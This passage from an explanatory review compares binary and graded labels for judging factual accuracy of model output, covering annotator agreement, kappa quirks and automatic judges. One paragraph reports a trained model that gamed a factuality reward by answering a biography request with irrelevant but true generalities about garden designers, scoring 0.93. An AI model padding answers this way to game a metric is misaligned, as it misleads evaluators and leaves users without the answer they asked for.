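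If GPT-OSS 120B, like GPT-4o, tended to choose the middle label, a strict rule might have removed much of that gap. The overview reports only half-credit scores for citations, which aren't enough to check this. A score of 50% could mean that every sentence was partly supported, or that half were fully supported and half not at all.

Upadhyay and colleagues gave half a point for a partly supported sentence, but in the same evaluation they used a stricter rule to measure how complete an answer was. They counted an essential fact only if the answer fully supported it. For example, one answer got no credit for partly supporting the statement that events such as the Olympics and the World Cup foster national pride.

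### The defence of binary labels

*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 automatic methods for detecting unsupported text, contains a direct defence of binary labels. It combines 11 datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and claims for fact-checking, and reduces all their labels to consistent or inconsistent with a source. It gives three main reasons:

- Binary labels are easy to standardise, because most existing datasets have no finer ones in common.
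- They suit filtering, where a program must either keep or reject a text.
- Models were still at an early stage, so coarse labels were enough. Researchers in machine translation had found finer labels useful only after years of progress.

Standardising the labels let researchers compare methods across very different tasks, but it also merged different kinds of failure. For SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries, three experts rated consistency from 1 to 5. *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if all three gave it a 5, so a summary rated 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one rated 1 by all three. About 18% of the summaries got that label, which doesn't show how many had only a small flaw.

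Binary labels removed different distinctions from other datasets. A claim from *FEVER* counts as inconsistent whether the evidence refutes it or is insufficient. In a dataset of chatbot replies, the inconsistent group includes replies with invented facts and generic replies that may have done no harm.

Lin, Hilton and Evans used a more lenient cutoff for TruthfulQA, their test of common misconceptions. They converted their human graders' labels into truth scores from 0 to 1 and counted an answer as truthful if it scored at least 0.5. An answer that scored 0.5 therefore counted the same as a perfect one, though a rule as strict as SummEval's would have counted it as false. Two published percentages can both be called "the share of accurate answers" even if one counts answers in the middle of the scale as accurate and the other counts them as inaccurate.

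The argument from filtering shows that some decisions are binary, but graded labels can still inform those decisions. A hospital and a film website could use the same three-level labels, with the hospital rejecting every summary that is less than fully supported and the website also accepting those with partial support. With binary labels, the people who write the annotation instructions set the threshold for everyone, and anyone who needs a different one has to label the data again.

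### Whether models are still too weak to need finer labels

The third reason depended on the state of the technology, which has changed. In one *TRUE* dataset of 2,500 summaries from 2020, only 10.2% were consistent with their source. When about nine in ten summaries fail, a yes-or-no label is enough to show the problem and measure early progress.

By contrast, *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) describes the text of large language models as mostly factual. In one collection used in the study, which also includes summaries by older models, annotators found errors in 392 of 5,299 sentences (7%). In OpenAI's own test, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 4.5% of its claims. The condition in *TRUE* no longer holds for the leading models.

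The remaining errors are often small parts of sentences that are otherwise right. One summary by GPT-3.5 described Starrett Blade as a space pirate who is trapped by the feared Devil Garrett and fights for his life. Both events happen in the story, but Blade is a pirate hunter. A strict binary scheme would give this sentence the same label as a sentence with an entirely made-up plot.

Even with better models, graded labels aren't necessary everywhere. If errors are rare, researchers may learn more from describing each one than from adding another level to the scale. Zhong and Litman recommend looking for specific errors instead of relying only on overall scores.

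### One label for a whole summary

Zhong and Litman also tested how much it matters whether a long summary gets a binary label or a continuous score. The binary label is 0 if any sentence contains an error and 1 otherwise. The continuous score is the share of sentences (clauses in one dataset) that are consistent with the source.

When a whole text gets one binary label and a single error makes it fail, longer texts fail more often. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, 86% of three-sentence summaries will pass but only 46% of 15-sentence summaries will. A model that writes more could look worse even if its sentences are equally reliable.

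They ranked 11 automatic checkers by how well each matched the human labels. With binary labels, they measured how reliably a checker scored error-free summaries above faulty ones. With continuous labels, they measured the correlation between the checker's scores and the human ones. This table shows how similar the two rankings were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated:

| Collection | Summaries | Similarity of rankings |
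|---|---|---|
| UniSumEval | 980 | 0.99 |
| DiverSumm | 293 | 0.89 |
| LongEval | 80 | −0.09 |
| Ramprasad'24 | 200 | −0.18 |

Switching between binary and continuous labels barely changed the ranking of the checkers in the two largest collections, but it produced unrelated rankings in the other two. On Ramprasad'24, for example, Gemini ranked last of the 11 checkers with binary labels and first with continuous ones.

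In LongEval, nearly all the summaries contain an error, so most of them have the same binary label, however many errors they contain. The published scores imply that only five of the 80 summaries were free of errors, so the binary ranking depends heavily on how each checker scored those five.

Zhong and Litman conclude that continuous scores give a fuller picture unless most sentences in a dataset are inconsistent. Their results show that choosing binary or continuous scores can change which checker looks best, but they don't show which ranking is right. Some of the difference between the rankings may also come from the different statistics used in the two tests. Gemini gives each sentence a yes or a no, so a three-sentence summary can get only four different scores. The many ties this produces may lower Gemini's result more in the binary test.

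The continuous scores in this study, like those in FActScore, come from binary labels on smaller units. They give a reason not to judge a long text with a single verdict, but they don't show that each sentence needs a middle label.

### What the "unsupported" label contains

A binary label can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of training models to make fewer factual errors. They scored long answers with VeriScore, a program that extracts claims and checks each one against ten web search results. It labels each claim supported or unsupported, so a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it.

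Two of the researchers checked 300 of these claims by hand without seeing the program's verdicts. They could choose Supported, Not supported or Cannot tell. If the evidence covered only part of a claim, they had to choose Cannot tell, which they later counted as unsupported. The unsupported label therefore combined partial support with missing and conflicting evidence.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the program's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, which means that about a third of the claims the program rejected did have support.

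The effect on a score could be large. The program found support for 35% of the claims in biographies by Llama 3.1 8B before any extra training. If the same rates applied to all of those claims, the true figure would be about 57%:

0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

This is only a rough guide, because the audit left out claims on which the two researchers disagreed and deliberately sampled equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even at 57%, a small model writing about little-known people would make enough errors for a binary label to be useful.

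The source of evidence also affected the ranking. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the untrained Llama model's score fell from 35% to 14%, and two of the training methods went from scoring below it to scoring above it. The label set was the same in both cases, so a change in ranking doesn't always mean that the labels are too coarse.

Separate labels for partial support, missing evidence and contradiction would show how many of the "unsupported" claims were known to be false.

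Some other faults would not show up on any scale of truth. One of the training methods rewarded a model mainly for the share of its claims that had support. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the soil and climate. This answer earned 0.93 for factuality, where the maximum is just under 1. Its claims about garden designers are true, so they would also get top marks on a scale with five or ten levels. Their irrelevance shows up only if someone labels relevance separately. When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims, scores for models that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions.

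## Do more levels add accuracy or only disagreement?

Critics of fine scales argue that annotators can't reliably tell neighbouring levels apart, and that averaging several annotators' ratings doesn't fix this. If both points are right, the extra levels record only noise, and two levels would work just as well. Researchers can test both by having annotators rate the same claims on different scales.

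### Three, six and 101 levels

Roitero and colleagues had crowd workers rate 180 statements by politicians, 120 of which PolitiFact had already checked and 60 of which Australia's ABC had. Ten workers rated each statement on each of three scales: three levels, PolitiFact's six levels (with "Lie" in place of "Pants on Fire"), and 101 levels (a slider from 0 to 100). Each worker used only one scale and had to give a web page as evidence for every rating.

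Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131 on every scale, which means the workers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. This was as true with three levels as with 101, so the extra levels can't be the main cause of the disagreement. The researchers also merged levels on the finer scales, using many different cut points. This should have raised alpha if the extra levels had caused the disagreement, but alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15.

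Political bias also caused some of the disagreement. *Crowdsourcing truthfulness* (La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2020) found that workers tended to trust statements that matched their own political beliefs, even when experts had marked them false. Changing the number of levels would not remove that bias.

The finest scale did have a cost, because fewer workers completed the task:

| Levels | Completed | Gave up | Failed the quality checks |
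|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| 6 | 33% | 52% | 14% |
| 101 | 25% | 53% | 22% |

Workers gave up equally often on all three scales, so the difference comes from the quality checks. To pass, a worker had to spend at least two seconds on each statement and rate an obviously false statement lower than an obviously true one. Someone who rated those two statements at random would order them correctly 33% of the time with three levels and almost 50% of the time with 101, because ties are rarer. Nearly twice as many workers failed the checks with 101 levels as with three, even though the checks should have been easier to pass by guessing.

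Many workers also ignored most of the 101 levels. About 35% of their ratings were multiples of ten, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100. Someone who uses only those three values is in effect using a three-level scale. When La Barbera and colleagues compared PolitiFact's levels with a scale from 0 to 100, workers also tended to use a few extreme values instead of the full range.

To see whether the workers could separate neighbouring levels, Roitero and colleagues averaged the ten ratings for each statement. They then compared each pair of PolitiFact levels, using two statistical tests on each of the workers' scales. For levels one or two steps apart, almost none of the tests showed a significant difference. Even between Pants on Fire and True, the two ends of PolitiFact's scale, only four of the six tests did.

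These results support the critics' first point, but the tests were weak. With only 20 statements at each PolitiFact level, they could easily have missed a real difference. Merging PolitiFact's six levels into two produced a clear difference between true and false statements in every test, partly because each group then had 60 statements instead of 20.

The researchers merged the experts' levels here but left the workers' ratings unchanged, so the clear split between true and false appears in the ratings from both the 101-level slider and the three-level scale. This shows that workers can tell true from false on average, but not that they do so better with fewer levels.

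### What averaging can recover

Averaging can restore distinctions that individual annotators miss, provided that their errors are random and independent. Suppose that each rating is a claim's true level plus a random error, and that two claims are one level apart. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance that the average ratings of n annotators put the two claims in the right order is

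Φ(√n / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is two levels, a single annotator gets the order right 64% of the time and ten annotators get it right 87% of the time. Annotators who can barely separate neighbouring levels on their own can therefore do so fairly well as a group. If they all fall for the same misleading wording, however, averaging leaves the error in place.

*The Magnitude of Truth* (Soprano, Tapu and colleagues, 2025) compares a six-level scale with one that has no fixed levels. It uses 120 PolitiFact statements, 20 from each level, with ten ratings per statement on each scale. The six-level ratings came from an earlier study with the same design. On the scale without levels, workers could enter any positive number, so a statement that seemed twice as true as another would get twice the number.

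Because some workers used much larger numbers than others, the researchers converted each worker's ratings to a range from 0 to 5. They subtracted the worker's lowest rating, divided by the difference between the highest and the lowest, and multiplied by 5. If a worker's ratings were 2, 10 and 50, they would become 0, 0.83 and 5.

The table compares the ratings with PolitiFact's verdicts, first for individual workers and then after averaging:

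| Measure | Individual, six levels | Individual, any number | Averaged, six levels | Averaged, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level out of six | 29% | 24% | 37% | 32% |
| Correct after merging into three | 51% | 46% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct after merging into two | 65% | 63% | 83% | 80% |
| Agreement with experts (alpha) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Individual workers did better with six levels and agreed more with each other, with an alpha of 0.29 compared with 0.15. Some of this gap may come from the conversion, which turns every worker's lowest rating into 0 and highest into 5, even if the worker thought all the statements were about half true.

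After averaging, accuracy did not differ significantly between the scales. But the test used only 120 statements, so the gap between 37% and 32% is about six statements, and six levels could still have a modest advantage that the test was too small to detect.

Averaging the workers' ratings improved accuracy on the broad verdict much more than on the exact level. Accuracy rose from 65% to 83% on two merged levels, but only from 29% to 37% on all six, where guessing would give 17%. Averages tend towards the middle of a scale. If eight workers give a Pants on Fire statement 0 and two give it 5, the average is 1, which is the value for False. The averaged six-level ratings were better at ordering statements, and put 81% of pairs in the same order as PolitiFact.

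The critics' second point is therefore too strong, but averaging requires several ratings per claim. Soprano and colleagues drew random samples of their ratings to see how many were enough. With one to three ratings per statement, ratings on the six-level scale agreed better with the experts' ratings than free numbers did. With four or more, the two scales did not differ significantly, and going from seven to ten brought no significant improvement on either. Researchers who have only one to three annotators per claim, as is common for model output, therefore have good reason to avoid very fine scales. The result doesn't show whether six levels are better than two.

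### A separate level for Half True

Researchers who reduce PolitiFact's six levels to three usually pair adjacent levels: Pants on Fire with False, Mostly False with Half True, and Mostly True with True. Soprano and colleagues propose keeping Half True on its own and grouping the three false levels below it and the two true levels above it.

Their reason is that the workers' average ratings did not rise in equal steps. Workers saw little difference between statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, False and Mostly False, or between those rated Mostly True and True. Their ratings changed most around Half True. A scale with one middle level would preserve the distinction workers noticed without the ones they mostly missed.

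The evidence for this is suggestive. All three groups differed significantly under both ways of merging, although Half True alone was more distinct from the neighbouring groups than Half True combined with Mostly False. The researchers also tested the new grouping on the same ratings they had based it on, and nobody in the study used a three-level scale.

The position of Half True also depended on the scale. With six levels, workers' ratings of Half True statements differed significantly from those of Mostly True statements but not from those of Mostly False ones. With free numbers, they differed significantly from those of Mostly False statements but not from those of Mostly True ones. Binary labels are therefore most likely to be inconsistent for Half True statements, which is a good reason to give these statements their own label.

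### The missing comparison with two levels

Neither experiment asked anyone to choose between true and false. Roitero and colleagues considered a binary choice meaningful and often needed in real applications, but their coarsest scale had three levels. All the two-level results come from merging levels after people had made their judgments, so they can't show how people would choose between two verdicts.

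The experiments also used politicians' statements, which PolitiFact chooses partly because they may be misleading. Workers had to find their own evidence and may have disagreed because they read different pages. By contrast, annotators who check a language model's answer often receive the source, and many of the claims they check are routine facts such as dates and job titles.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people labelled the same claims from language models using both a set of two labels and a set of three or more.

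The nearest equivalent used language models as the annotators. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, gave Llama 3 models 17,856 PolitiFact claims and asked for a verdict from five, three or two labels. They merged PolitiFact's own ratings to match, and counted Half True as true in the two-label version. These are the results for the best model, Llama 3.3 70B with evidence from the web:

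| Labels | Accuracy | Expected from guessing | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 40.5% | 21.3% | 0.24 |
| Three | 58.9% | 37.1% | 0.35 |
| Two | 73.4% | 50.1% | 0.47 |

The last column uses the same correction as kappa, and the model did better with fewer labels even after it.

This shows that telling five levels apart is harder than telling two apart, but not that asking for five levels makes the broad verdict worse. To test that, a researcher could merge the model's five-label verdicts into two and see whether their accuracy falls below 73.4%. Sahitaj and colleagues found that the number of labels made no measurable difference to the quality of the model's written explanations, so the extra labels don't seem to have harmed its reasoning.

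### High agreement with three levels

Annotators can agree closely on a middle label when the task is narrow enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 language models answer 222 questions about clinical guidelines and back every claim with an exact quotation. A judge model then decided whether the quotations supported all, some or none of a claim, or contradicted it.

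One claim was that a patient should take 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the 12th week, so the claim was partially supported. An annotator can check this by comparing two short texts, without searching for evidence or deciding how much context a voter needs.

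Two people labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. When unsupported and contradicted claims were combined into one level, the kappa between the two people was 0.85, and their kappas with the judge were 0.86 and 0.81.

The researchers chose the sample by the judge's labels rather than at random, taking 30 claims it had called fully supported, 30 it had called partially supported and 10 it had called neither. Of all 7,049 claims it judged, it called 55% fully supported, 43% partially supported and less than 2% neither. Adjusting the results to match those shares gives kappas of about 0.88 and 0.85 between the judge and the two people, so the choice of sample doesn't seem to have inflated the agreement.

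Agreement may also have been easier because both people were study authors, who presumably knew the definitions well, and because the test had only 70 claims. Automatic judges agreed less with each other. On the full set of claims, the main judge had a kappa of 0.79 with GPT-5 mini and 0.65 with Grok 4.3.

The middle level made a large difference to the results. The judge found full support for only 38% of the 645 quoted claims by Claude Opus 5, but at least partial support for 99.7%. A strict binary label would put the other 62% in the same category as claims with no support, although only two claims had none. A lenient label would make the model look almost perfect and hide its difference from GPT-5.4, which had full support for 77% of its claims.

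Most of Opus 5's partly supported claims were also not invented. Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that the model had read and found the missing evidence for 316 of the 345 claims whose evidence they tried to complete. The model had usually quoted too little of the text.

Other studies with three levels have had much lower agreement:

| What people rated | Who rated it | Agreement |
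|---|---|---|
| Truth of politicians' statements (Roitero and colleagues) | Crowd workers | Alpha of 0.13 at most |
| Support from a cited passage (Thakur and colleagues) | A human judge and GPT-4o | Kappa of 0.33 |
| Support from exact quotations (Zhang and colleagues) | Two of the study's authors | Kappa of 0.85 |

Another three-level study falls between these. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a paper on language models' susceptibility to misinformation, two annotators rated the harm in 60 replies. Their kappa was 0.54, or 0.67 when disagreements between neighbouring levels counted less.

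The number of levels can't explain this variation, because it was the same every time. The annotators' evidence, their training and the definition of the middle label all differed. As with the grey labels for summaries, a middle label that someone can check is likely to produce better agreement than one based on a general impression.

### Why kappa values from different scales are hard to compare

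It is tempting to compare the kappa from a three-level study with the kappa from a binary one and conclude that the label set with the higher value is more reliable. But the value changes with the label set even when the annotators' opinions stay the same. The two people in the study by Zhang and colleagues labelled 70 claims once, and their labels give these results:

| Labels | Percent agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
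|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 91.4% | 41.6% | 0.85 |
| Strict collapse | 94.3% | 50.0% | 0.89 |
| Lenient collapse | 95.7% | 80.9% | 0.78 |

As with the labels from Thakur and colleagues, kappa is lower after a lenient collapse than after a strict one, because passes become so common. Judged by kappa alone, three levels might look more reliable than two, or less reliable, depending on which collapse the researchers chose.

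Kappa can be negative even when people agree on most items. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts reviewed automatic annotations of AI systems' scientific work. Two of them agreed on 92.1% of 542 items, but their kappa was −0.014 because one label was so common that chance would have produced about 92.2% agreement. In such a case, adding a middle label that people use can raise kappa simply by spreading the ratings more evenly across the labels.

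Other measures avoid this problem but can overstate agreement. In the 2026 study *From Judgments to Issues*, two annotators rated a language model's legal summaries from 1 to 5, and most ratings were near the top. The study called kappa unstable under these conditions and relied on Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to uneven labels and gives partial credit for near misses. For one quality, AC2 was 0.93 even though the annotators chose the same level only 64.3% of the time. When nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5, most disagreements are near misses, so a high AC2 doesn't show that people can tell the two levels apart.

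The choice of measure matters most on very fine scales. *How Many Truth Levels?* (Roitero, Demartini and colleagues, 2018) compared ratings from 0 to 100 with free numbers in a pilot with 60 statements. For the free numbers, alpha was close to zero, while Φ, another measure of agreement, averaged about 0.8. The same ratings could therefore look almost random or highly consistent, depending on the measure. Soprano and colleagues also warned against directly comparing alphas between their two scales, because alpha treats ordered levels and free numbers differently. Their values of 0.29 and 0.15 don't mean that workers agreed twice as much with six levels.

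To test more fairly whether the finer scale leads to more correct verdicts, researchers can convert both sets of labels to the same levels and compare them with the same reference labels. Even this test favours the coarser scale if the reference labels have no middle level, because distinctions missing from the reference cannot improve the score.

### How automatic judges use extra levels

Automatic judges can score thousands of answers, but the scale still affects their verdicts. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six tests that covered truthfulness, toxicity and summary quality, among other things.

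The average scores from people and models matched best on the scale from 0 to 5 and worst on the scale from 0 to 10. If a wider range simply added noise, the scale from 0 to 100 should have been the worst. But this experiment varied the range of numbers more than the number of levels, because raters could use fractions on every scale. A score of 3.7 out of 5, for example, is as fine a distinction as 74 out of 100. The experiment also had no binary scale, and the best range differed between tests.

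More levels may make a judge more sensitive to the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on tasks that included deciding whether a statement was correct, yes or no, and rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. The study measured how often a judge's verdict changed between wordings, then subtracted how often it changed when the wording was the same.

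Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording affected five-point coherence ratings about three times as much as it affected the next most sensitive of their four tasks. Coherence was still the most sensitive task when they collapsed the five points into two, so the number of levels can't be the whole explanation. Coherence may be harder to judge than truth. They measured only consistency, so a judge that gave the same wrong answer every time would get a perfect score.

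Removing a middle label can change which judge looks best. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had language models judge whether other models had used software tools correctly, with verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1. It then converted these to binary verdicts by counting every 0.5 as a match with the reference label. GPT-5.4 had used 0.5 for 28.2% of its verdicts, and its score rose by 11.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B gained 13.0 points and replaced QwQ-32B in first place. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.03.

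*AgentJudgeBench* concludes from this that the middle verdict is "not random noise" and recommends keeping it. The ranking alone doesn't establish that, because a judge that chose 0.5 at random would also gain from a rule that counts every 0.5 as correct, and the judges that chose it most often would gain the most. The conclusion would be better supported if judges chose 0.5 mainly for cases that careful human annotators also find partly correct.

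There is a theoretical reason to keep at least one middle level. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats a pass or fail as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, one model's answers score 0.4 and 0.6, and another's score 0.1 and 0.9. Both models get one fail and one pass, although the second model's passing answer is much better and its failing answer much worse. A second cutoff at 0.8, separating partial from full success, would give the answers that scored 0.6 and 0.9 different grades.

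Cole tested this on a judge's scores for mathematics and science answers, using 14 changes that stretched the hidden scores away from the cutoff or squeezed them towards it. All 14 changes were visible with three grades, but none in the binary verdicts. The result depends on assumptions about how the hidden scores are distributed. These assumptions held approximately for the mathematics and science answers but failed on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Cole recommends at least three grades, but adds that some distortions remain however many grades are used, so researchers also need to check apparent improvements against outside evidence.
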